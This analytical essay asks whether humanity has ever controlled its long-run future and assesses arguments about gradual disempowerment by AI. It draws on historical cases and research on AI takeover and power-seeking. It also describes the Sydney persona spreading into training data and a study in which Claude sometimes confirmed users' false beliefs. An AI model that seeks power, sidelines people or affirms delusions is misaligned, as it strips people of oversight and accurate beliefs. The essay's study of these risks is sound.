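Garfinkel names the early Christians as an exception to his claim, and Christianity has shaped law, marriage and the calendar for well over a thousand years. But they are a poor example of people choosing the long-run future, because many of them expected the world to end soon and meant to save souls rather than found a civilisation. Competition between religions probably also helped Christianity last. A religion whose followers are expected to seek converts and raise their children in it will tend to outgrow one without those expectations, and the support of Roman emperors from the fourth century made Christianity more attractive. Assadi argues that many features of world religions don't seem to be the ones that give the greatest competitive advantage. That is compatible with competition having helped Christianity, since the features that help a religion spread may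 not help a society defeat its rivals.

The framers of the United States Constitution did think about posterity. In 1787 delegates debated and agreed on a constitution in Philadelphia, although Ferguson had written twenty years earlier that "no constitution is formed by concert". That same year John Adams, whom Assadi quotes, predicted that the institutions Americans were making would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and warned that a wrong start might be impossible to correct except by accident. The Constitution has been in force since 1789, and the government it describes, with a president, two houses of Congress and a supreme court, is still recognisable.

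Much of what followed was not part of the plan. Many of the framers distrusted political parties, which formed within a few years. They also compromised over slavery, and the country later fought a civil war over it that killed more than 600,000 people. It's hard to tell whether competition favoured the Constitution. The United States became the most powerful country in the world, but it also had a continent's worth of land and resources, and several countries that copied its system ended up with dictators. The Constitution has lasted partly because it is very hard to amend, so the founders' choice has been partly a constraint on later Americans. *On the emergence of history's reins* puts political institutions among the forces that people chose but can't easily change, even when circumstances are no longer what the founders had in mind.

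Abolition is a better case, because it changed a practice that had been common for thousands of years and campaigners got much of what they asked for. From the 1780s a British movement set out to end the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act to abolish slavery in most British colonies in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil did so in 1888, and it is now illegal almost everywhere. Abolition was less complete in practice than in law. Britain paid £20 million in compensation to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, and planters brought in indentured workers from India to replace them. In a 2022 report, the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour.

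Historians disagree about whether slavery would have ended anyway. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against it once the plantation colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament acted. The cost of enforcement supports Drescher, because it suggests that Britain was not acting for economic gain. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year for sixty years.

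On the other hand, the more industrial side won the American Civil War, and Britain could carry out its campaign for abolition because it was rich and had the strongest navy. Competition may therefore have allowed abolition to spread without starting it. Competition also hasn't made abolition irreversible, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both ran enormous systems of forced labour long after the campaigners appeared to have won.

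The eradication of smallpox had a clearer goal. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide programme in 1958, and the World Health Organization stepped it up in 1967, when the disease still infected millions of people a year. Health workers learned that they could often stop an outbreak by finding cases quickly and vaccinating the people around them, instead of vaccinating whole populations. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Eradication also had unwanted consequences. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people now have no immunity to smallpox, which makes the virus more dangerous as a weapon, and the Soviet Union secretly worked on turning it into one.

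Competition between countries did little to hinder the eradication of smallpox, because no country gained from having the disease and each could save the cost of vaccination once it was gone. Eradication is also unusually easy to maintain, because nobody has to keep cooperating to suppress a virus that no longer circulates, as long as the remaining laboratory stocks stay contained.

Banning the chemicals that thin the ozone layer was harder, because the companies that made and used CFCs profited from them. Chemists warned about the damage in 1974, British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a commercial reason to join, and eventually every country did. The largest American producer also came to support controls,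 and firms that could make substitutes stood to gain from the controls.

The treaty has had side effects and at least one serious breach. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical had risen again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell within a few years. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. This case meets the strong standard for a single goal, because governments had real alternatives, understood roughly how they differed, chose one, and are getting it.

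### How far ahead people have steered

In *Future Influence Is Hard*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that people can do much about the distant future even when they know what is coming. He imagines someone a thousand years ago who knew roughly how civilisation would develop, including that an industrial revolution was likely within a few millennia. This person would still have found it very hard to change the course of events. They might have slightly improved the prospects of their family, or perhaps their nation, but most of their options would have affected only the next few years or decades.

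Hanson was responding to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had said in an interview that people alive now can make a "spectacular difference" to the future of life for billions of years. Hanson argues that either individuals have always had such influence, which seems false, or the present is very unusual, in which case Tegmark needs concrete reasons for thinking so. He suspects that people overestimate their influence because talking about the distant future is a way of affirming their values. He claims only that an individual's share of influence is probably small, not that influence is impossible.

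What one person can do is the wrong measure of collective control. No single person could have ended slavery, but a movement backed by a parliament and a navy could do a lot to end it. Hanson's point about distance is harder to answer. The outcomes people have deliberately brought about have lasted for decades or, in the case of abolition and the Constitution, a couple of centuries. Christianity's influence has lasted much longer, but its founders weren't planning for two thousand years of it. There doesn't seem to be a case in which people chose an outcome a thousand years ahead and their choice brought it about.

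The successes are also recent, and Assadi gives two reasons to think the modern period may be unusual. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. If growth stops and populations catch up, that surplus could disappear. Technology has also changed too fast for competition to weed out practices that do badly at a given level of technology. If change slows down, competition may weed them out. Abolition has survived for about two centuries under these conditions, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would survive without them.

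By the weak standard, humanity has had some control for a long time, since history would have gone differently if enough people had acted differently. Farming may be an exception, because nearly everyone on several continents would have had to act differently. By the strong standard, governments have controlled a few particular outcomes since the middle of the twentieth century, and abolition comes close to meeting that standard for a much bigger outcome. No recorded case comes close to meeting it for the long-run trajectory as a whole, so Garfinkel is right in the sense he intended.

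His "never" does obscure how much has changed. In 8000 BC nobody could have organised a worldwide campaign, and by the end of the twentieth century governments had organised at least two. In all the clearest successes except the Constitution, people got rid of something, whether a disease, a group of chemicals or a legal institution. It is probably easier to agree on what to abolish than on what kind of civilisation to build, and a world that could agree only on what to abolish would still leave most of its future to competition and drift.

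## How could humanity lose control it never had?

The economist Tyler Cowen called *Gradual Disempowerment* one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was far from convinced, asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that no single entity was ever in charge, but that people were the most powerful optimisers on the planet, so their preferences and decisions shaped what happened more than anything else did.

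The spread of farming suggests that people's decisions can shape what happens without giving them the future they want. But people may have something to lose even if they have never met the strong standard of control. It might be their near-monopoly on purposeful action, the prospect of controlling the future one day, or just the fact that economies and governments can't run without them.

### Noise and rivals

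The monopoly answer goes back to an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI. One participant pictured the world as people trying to bring things about, plus a lot of noise that interferes with their efforts. Noise here means whatever nobody aimed at, such as the side effects of a technology that nobody understood. Whether one planner or millions of people make the decisions is a separate matter, since people are deciding either way.

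In this picture, people can lack control because noise outweighs their efforts, or because their efforts are only a small part of all the purposeful effort in the world. Similarly, someone can lose control of their life by being disorganised or by selling their time to an employer. Humanity has always lacked control because of noise, but its efforts have never been only a small part of the world's purposeful effort.

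Suppose that a hundred equally strong pushes determine where a society goes.

| | Pushes by people | Pushes by AI systems | Accidental pushes | People's share of all pushes | People's share of purposeful pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy world | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 100% |
| AI world | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10% | 11% |

People account for a tenth of what happens in both worlds, so someone who looked only at their effect on events would see no difference. But better understanding can remove noise, while it does very little to reduce a rival's influence. If people learned to prevent every accident, they would make all the remaining pushes in the noisy world, but still only ten out of ninety in the AI world.

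The example assumes that people all push the same way, and mostly they don't. If five push north and five push south, they have a monopoly on purposeful effort but go nowhere, like Engels's tugs pulling against each other. Competitive pressure can also push steadily in one direction for thousands of years, so it isn't really noise. People's monopoly until now was therefore never enough to give them control.

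It's also unclear whose effort an AI system's work should count as. When a secretary types a letter that the boss dictated, we say the boss wrote it. If AI systems faithfully carry out people's instructions, their eighty pushes arguably belong to people too, and the human share stays at 100%. It falls only if the systems act on goals that nobody gave them, or if people supervise them so loosely that nobody can be said to have chosen what they do. The reading-group answer identifies something that would be new in history, but how much people would lose depends on whose effort the systems' work counts as.

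### Losing a prospect

A commenter under Garfinkel's note suggested that misaligned AI could make humanity lose the *potential* to control its future. Humanity could lose this potential without ever having had control. A seventeen-year-old who has never voted loses the chance to vote if her country abolishes elections a week before she turns eighteen. An asteroid that killed everyone in 8000 BC would have destroyed whatever chance humanity had of choosing its future, though nobody alive then was choosing it.

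But almost anything can count as a potential. The law will give the seventeen-year-old the vote on a set date. Someone who never buys a lottery ticket could also become a millionaire, but we wouldn't say that they lose a fortune when the lottery closes. For humanity's potential to be more like the vote than the fortune, people must be able to take some route from the present to control, and whether they take it must depend partly on them.

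Unlike early farmers, people today may have a way to choose humanity's trajectory, since governments have managed to cooperate worldwide on smallpox and the ozone layer. But choosing a trajectory would take much better foresight and more durable agreements than those efforts did, and nobody has shown that people can achieve either.

How much humanity stands to lose therefore depends on how likely it was to gain control. If it had a 20% chance of eventually doing so and AI cut this to 5%, it would have lost three-quarters of that chance. If the chance was always one in a thousand, there was little to lose. Garfinkel thinks no generation has chosen the future because competition is too strong, and this competition is also a reason to suspect that the chance is small.

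This reading is coherent, and it may well describe what many people worry about. But it turns a warning about losing something into a forecast of what people might otherwise have achieved. It also doesn't explain how AI would take that prospect away, other than by killing everyone.

### Systems that need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose the influence they already have over economies, governments and other large systems. In their account, these systems currently do a fair job of giving people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thought. If they came to need people less, both kinds of influence would weaken. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more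 effectively. The systems also affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. If enough of them went wrong together, people would lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

A cup of coffee shows how the economy depends on people. Farmers, dockers and baristas help provide it because they want to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because she has a job too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Nobody designed this loop, but it ties production to what people want, or at least people with money. If AI did the work, people would no longer earn the wages that pay for the coffee.

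Earlier machines didn't break the loop, because they took over particular tasks and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do both, and that competition would then push firms to use it. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that they think AI will take, which would make employers need AI more. In a simplified model that they present, wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. If the model is even roughly right, rising wages during the transition would give little assurance that wages will stay high.

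People could lose influence even as they grew richer. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people's total income grew fivefold, everyone could live far better while the human share of income fell from nearly all of it to about 5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities hard to afford.

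David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, expects that stage to come late. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, he imagines a family that lives in luxury on an acre of land and has more or less opted out of the economy. Eventually the government, or whatever runs things by then, comes to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds that it finds more deserving.

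States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has to find troops who will do it, and they may have relatives in the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that taxed AI companies and had automated its police and army would have much less reason to worry about public opinion. Duvenaud adds that unemployed citizens would have more time to protest, which might lead governments to restrict their freedom.

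Ideas and customs depend on people to spread them. Some do harm, but a custom that destroys the communities that practise it tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, an ideology could thrive however badly its human followers fared. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users shared the conversations and journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading in this case, so it is at best weak evidence that a culture could persist without them.

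### How much does being needed protect people?

States that live on oil revenue (rentier states) are the closest thing to a test of this argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that rulers who can get rich from oil have less reason to provide their people with education or freedom. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call their version of the argument "The Intelligence Curse", after this "resource curse". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same idea to governments that will one day live on taxes from AI, and concludes that they should pass laws to share the money before they lose the incentive to do so.

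That paper also claims that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their rulers spend heavily on citizens but give them little say in government, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it is one of the world's most secure democracies, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. So institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades and where the government still needs its people for nearly everything else.

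Being needed has often done people little good. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers, but used whips and patrols to control them rather than granting them rights. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while depending on human labour. They claim only that this dependence left people some influence and meant that systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

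However, many people do well without being needed. In the discussion under *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit's follow-up to the paper, one reader asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another answered that those who do contribute care about their relatives. Pensioners can also vote. Affection and votes evidently help protect people who aren't needed, and the paper probably gives both too little weight. But pensioners have always depended on workers who were fond of them, which may not be true of people who depend on AIs.

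### Why the systems might not correct one another

Governments could regulate companies that stop serving people, and voters could replace governments that don't, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments and voters. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that gained from replacing workers with AI would have the same incentive, and each success would give them more money to spend on further influence.

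Trying to fix one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, just as it stops needing them. Putting the state in charge of protecting culture from AI would give it more power over what citizens hear and believe.

The "shell game" in the title of Kulveit's follow-up refers to a related mistake. As a commenter on the post summarises it, people who study one part of society assume that another part, which they know less well, will deal with the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, may be an example. It discusses "A-corps", corporations through which AI systems could come to hold much of the economy's wealth, and says the remedies for non-economic disempowerment will be political, because people will still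 be able to vote and regulate AI. They probably will, but a vote has an effect only if officials and police act on the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which elections continue but matter less and less.

### Would anyone keep power?

The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems weren't paid, all income would go to these human owners. If they were paid, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone could make more copies, and governments could tax whatever was left. A few people would probably end up owning nearly everything, which would be bad for most of humanity but wouldn't be a loss of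 power by humans as a whole.

Duvenaud replies, in the interview with Wiblin, that owning things doesn't guarantee keeping them. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly failed to share in the wealth that followed. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Humans who own an economy they neither run nor understand might find that nobody respects their property rights any more. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" of how people would end up without even a small share. His examples are also less worrying than they sound, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people and some of their descendants are still very rich.

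Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. If AI systems do what their users want, he argued, shareholders and politicians will ask them whether a proposed change would take away their own power, and will reject it if so. Self-interest is enough for this, even if they don't cooperate or care about humanity. A co-author acknowledged in reply that the paper hadn't directly addressed this obvious objection.

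The paper's defenders replied that leaders have less freedom than Greenblatt supposes. Prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions as much as they direct them, and those who stop to think may lose to rivals who don't. Good advice might not help if acting on it requires rivals to hold back as well. If agreements to hold back are easy to make, humanity may be fine, but if they are hard, leaders could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". This can certainly happen in an arms race, but it seems harder to believe of the last few people in charge, who would be giving up their own power and would have only a handful of others to negotiate with.

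Several readers asked for a concrete story in which nobody keeps power, and *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to give one. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, using systems that don't seek power but aren't quite aligned. People who hand over more to AI get ahead of their neighbours. They also adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the belief that an AI system's pointless projects are as worthwhile as anything humans do. Most people prefer systems that don't tell them what they are losing. In the end, AI systems divert more than 99% of what they produce to their own ends, and the people who object are too few to matter.

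The writer found this story more convincing than expected, but still guesses that if AI is aligned, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The writer also points out that a slow process leaves time to respond, with help from AI. But "gradual" may mean only a few years. Zvi doubts that countries unable to agree to pause AI development could agree to limit AI's use, which he thinks would be much harder.

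### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios leave out politics. These scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, form movements and fight over it, and that their expectations could cause upheaval before the most advanced systems arrived. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them.

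This is a fair criticism of the paper's tone, since much of the paper reads as though only companies and states act. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that AI would weaken the means of resistance, because a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers, and automated police don't change sides. Jedlička shows that the future is less predictable than the paper suggests, and some of the paths he adds may turn out better, but he doesn't show that the people who resist would win. A country may also have little choice about following a path its rivals have already taken, as Japan found when it industrialised.

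### Control or leverage?

The most defensible meaning of "losing control" is that people stop being needed. People are needed now, and it's possible to check whether that is changing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. If people stopped being needed, humanity could also lose its prospects of gaining control. British campaigners against the slave trade refused to buy slave-grown sugar and sent Parliament hundreds of petitions. They had some hope of success because merchants wanted customers and politicians wanted public support. Without this kind of leverage, people would find it much harder to begin to control their future.

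"Control" is the wrong word for what most people could lose. Farmers and factory workers were needed throughout the changes that made the modern world, but being needed didn't let them choose those changes. They did have some ability to make powerful people and institutions take account of them. Most of humanity could lose that ability while a few owners and officials gained more control over the future than anyone has ever had. People could also lose it and still live comfortably for a long time, if those who no longer needed them continued to treat them well.

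## Would individual people have less influence than before?

Nobody chose the modern world, but individual people have always decided some things, and a few have decided a great deal. Under the influence version, the first of Garfinkel's three replacements for the warning, if people mess up on AI, even the most powerful individuals "will have unusually little influence over their own lives" or over the world around them. This claim concerns only what particular people can do, so we can assess it without settling whether humanity can be in control of anything.

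"Unusually little" influence means less than people have normally had. A future in which people merely have little influence would not be new, since a medieval serf had little say in where she lived or whom she worked for. But Garfinkel doesn't specify what is normal. The most respected elder in a foraging band might have swayed a few dozen people, so a world in which nobody could sway more than that would be unusual by today's standards but not by those of twenty thousand years ago.

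The phrase "even the most powerful" makes the claim much more demanding. If one person keeps a normal amount of influence, the influence version is false, however badly everyone else has fared. But the phrase also describes a situation that would be new, in which nobody has a normal amount of influence. Conquests and revolutions have taken influence away from huge numbers of people, but somebody else has usually gained it.

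A person can also have a lot of influence over their own life without having much over the world. A retired billionaire, for example, may do as she likes all day but have little effect on the wider world. A wartime prime minister may be in the opposite position, directing armies but having hardly any time to himself.

### Life in the Matrix

Garfinkel's comparison with *The Matrix* shows the difference between influence over one's own life and influence over the long-run future. The people in the film's simulation go to work, fall in love and pay rent without knowing that machines are keeping their bodies in pods. They have no say in what happens over the next thousand years, but a forager had hardly any either, since she couldn't have stopped her distant descendants from taking up farming.

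If another member of the band became overbearing, however, she might be able to leave and join relatives elsewhere. An office worker in the Matrix can't leave a pod that he doesn't know he is in, and the machines can change his simulated surroundings at any time. The simulation's president of the United States is in a pod too, so the film also illustrates the phrase "even the most powerful".

One could dispute Garfinkel's claim that people in the Matrix "certainly" have much less control over their own lives. The office worker chooses his job and his friends, and these choices affect what he experiences. He may even have more careers open to him than the forager had. But he lacks a true picture of what his choices do and any way to end the arrangement. Garfinkel is right only if control over one's life includes both. It probably does, though whether someone who never finds out would have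 any reason to mind is a question about preferences.

### One vote among billions

A simple calculation shows why Garfinkel needs both qualifiers. Suppose a group must choose between two options, and everyone except one person votes by tossing a fair coin. The remaining person's vote changes the result only if the others tie. Four other voters can vote in 16 equally likely ways, six of which are ties, so the chance of a tie is 6/16, or 0.375.

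With an even number N of other voters, the chance of a tie is the number of ways to choose half of them, divided by 2 to the power N. For large N, this is very close to √(2/(πN)). The last column below shows this chance multiplied by N, which is the average number of other people for whom one vote decides the outcome.

| Other voters | Chance that one vote decides | Chance × number of other people |
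|---|---|---|
| 100 (a large foraging band) | 0.08 | 8 |
| 5 million (very roughly, the world before farming) | 0.00036 | 1,800 |
| 8 billion (roughly the world today) | 0.000009 | 71,000 |

A person's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 9,000 times smaller in a vote of the whole world than in a band of foragers. If the influence version were about the average person's say in collective decisions, population growth would already have made it true, regardless of AI.

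In the last column, influence increases with group size, because the number of people affected grows faster than the chance of deciding shrinks. In a bigger group, a person's vote is much less likely to determine her own circumstances, but it affects more people on average. So even in this very simple model, whether a person's influence has fallen depends on whether it is influence over her own life or over the world.

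Real voters don't choose at random, and even a slight lean towards one option greatly reduces the influence of a single vote in a large electorate. If each of the others had a 51% chance of choosing the first option, a vote in the band would still have a 0.078 chance of deciding the result, almost the same as before. In the world vote, the chance would be a decimal point followed by nearly 700,000 zeros before the first other digit. Influence is also unequal. In the coin-tossing world vote, the typical margin is only about 90,000, so anyone who could deliver a bloc of 180,000 votes, or one voter in every 45,000, would decide the result about 95% of the time. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose pointed out in 1946 that a small, determined group can dominate a large, indifferent electorate in this way.

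The average person's say can therefore shrink almost to nothing while a few people have more influence than anyone had before. This is roughly what happened as states grew. Because the influence version includes the phrase "even the most powerful", it describes a reversal for the people at the top, who have so far gained influence. Without that phrase, it could describe a trend that is thousands of years old.

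### Power over people and power to do things

Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not automatically become less powerful if AI systems became very powerful. The argument that they would relies on two different meanings of "power". One is power over other people, which is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. The other is power to do things, which is the capacity to act in a broad range of ways. One person can gain this second kind of power without others losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may get rich and so become able to do much more, and her patients can do more as well because they are alive and healthy.

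The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about the power to do things. Money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to acquire them. This argument alone doesn't show that people would lose anything. Even having power over people doesn't necessarily disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit.

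Bales distinguishes several ways people could lose out. "Domination" is illegitimate power over someone. "Incapacitation" is the loss of the ability to build a good day-to-day life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Incapacitation corresponds fairly well to Garfinkel's "their own lives", and disenfranchisement to "the world around them".

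AI systems would need both the ability and a reason to dominate people. Bales suggests that they might do it to obtain people's labour or to stop people from switching them off. But very weak systems couldn't overpower anyone, and extremely strong ones might have little use for human workers and face little threat from human resistance. Domination is most likely between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, though he isn't sure that this zone exists. Even there, it might be cheaper and safer for systems to pay people than to force them.

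People could also lose out without anyone giving them orders, if AI systems took resources that people need. How much the systems took would depend on their goals. A system whose goal is to give good advice on one share trade within the next minute needs very little, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, might never have enough. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and have unlimited ambitions, but he considers the arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

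The most powerful people are the hardest to disempower, because they own the most resources and would probably control the best AI systems. This matters more for the influence version than for weaker worries. An AI employer that treated its workers badly might dominate them without affecting its human shareholders. Only something close to the radical scenarios would leave the shareholders with unusually little influence too.

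However, disenfranchisement and the influence version don't always go together. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He counts this as disenfranchisement because people would have no say in most of what civilisation was doing, though he accepts that some would deny that it is disempowerment at all. But presidents and billionaires could have as much influence over their own lives and the Earth as they have now. Their *share* of influence over everything would be tiny, like a single voter's share in a world vote, but it's hard to see why they would have less influence than before.

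### A ruler with obedient AI

The influence version has more trouble with a future in which people's AI systems obey them. Suppose a general seizes power with AI systems that do exactly what he tells them. They guard the borders, read everyone's messages and run the factories, so he no longer needs other people's cooperation. Citizens can't vote him out or leave the country, and he decides what work they do, if any.

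Nearly everyone in this world has lost influence over both their own lives and wider events. But the general has more influence than any ruler in history, so it isn't true that even the most powerful individuals have unusually little. The influence version, as worded, is therefore false in a world that most people would regard as a catastrophe.

Bales's "disenfranchisement" doesn't cover the case either. He mentions that a group might use AI to disempower everyone else, but sets this aside to concentrate on takeovers by AI systems. On his definition, humanity is not disenfranchised if a single dictator's whims shape civilisation, because a human is still shaping it. His other two terms fit the general's subjects better, since they would be dominated and perhaps incapacitated.

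Garfinkel didn't claim that any one of his versions covered every danger, and the general's subjects would presumably have plenty of unmet preferences. Still, the influence version alone misses the general's regime, which is one of the more plausible dangers. Deleting "even the most powerful" would make it cover that regime, but would also bring back the population problem, since the average person's share of collective decisions has been falling for thousands of years.

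It would be better to ask how much influence the typical person has over her own life. Population growth doesn't automatically reduce that influence. In many countries, people now have far more say than their great-grandparents had in whom they marry and what work they do. If AI-backed rulers took these choices away, the typical person would have much less influence than before.

It is less clear whether that would be unusually little influence by historical standards. In *Bury the Chains* (2005), a history of the British campaign against slavery, Adam Hochschild estimates that well over three-quarters of the people alive at the end of the eighteenth century were in bondage of some kind, including serfdom. By that standard, the general's subjects might be in a fairly normal position. For most people today, though, the comparison that matters is probably with the freedoms they already have,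 and losing those would be bad even if it only returned people to the historical norm.

### Putting a number on influence

Measuring influence would make these comparisons less dependent on intuition. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent effective human agency at a given time by a score from 0 (people have no meaningful influence) to 1 (their influence is strong). But they offer the score only as conceptual shorthand. They don't calibrate the scale or measure anything with it, and they leave open how influence is distributed among people.

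The general's regime shows how much the result can depend on how individual scores are combined. If he scores 1 and each of eight billion subjects scores 0, the highest score is 1 but the average is practically 0. The influence version uses only the highest score. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that separate measures may be more informative than a single one, since economic benefits could rise while people's ability to challenge decisions fell. They also distinguish a low score from a permanent loss. A country under emergency rule might score very low for a year and then recover, so showing that people had lost their influence for good would also require evidence that they had no realistic way to get it back.

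Computer scientists have proposed more exact measures of an individual's power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which analyses how an AI adviser can erode a person's power, sets four requirements for such a measure. It must not depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have, it must count steering but not luck, it must have a meaningful zero and one, and it must support an index of how much power someone has lost.

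One well-known measure, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2021, averages the best results an agent could achieve for each of many possible goals. This requires an assumption about how likely each goal is. It also gives a high score to someone lucky enough to get good things whatever she does, even though she has no influence over what happens.

An older measure, called empowerment, avoids both problems by measuring how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Someone who can choose among eight doors, each of which reliably leads to a different room, has three bits of empowerment, because three yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one door out of eight. If an AI system locks six doors, she has one bit left. But the measure doesn't depend on where she wants to go, so losing six doors to rooms she would never enter counts the same as losing the six she cared about.

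*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to bring goals back in by treating human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. It develops measures of this power for individuals and groups, which AI systems could use to increase people's power and distribute it fairly. However, it leaves out people's ability to influence one another's power, and the general has a great deal of that ability.

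### Disempowerment in real conversations

The best evidence so far about real people comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and a third author, Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

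Researchers have studied "situational disempowerment." A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might come to wrongly believe that the land is scrubland. She might see the facts correctly but give in to pressure to put economic needs above nature. Or she might let an AI draft a public comment that doesn't express what she thinks.

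This definition differs sharply from the influence version. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her own values. Someone ruled by the general might therefore count as empowered if she understands what has happened to her. People in the Matrix would not, because almost everything they believe about their situation is false.

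A transcript rarely shows a user's values or what she did afterwards, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out conversations in which disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, it would count as severe if the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or if a user handed over many decisions in different parts of her life. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's own summary of the study and a chart in it.

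| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | about 1 in 47 | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but many people use chatbots. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

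In 0.048% of conversations with Claude, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

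Claude seldom pushed people against their wishes. Users asked what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and mostly accepted the answer. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude goes along with it. But deferring to an adviser doesn't necessarily reduce a person's influence, since a patient who follows a good doctor's advice usually gets more of what she wants. Sharma and colleagues therefore count deference as disempowering only when it leads people to believe false things, adopt someone else's values or act in ways that don't fit their own.

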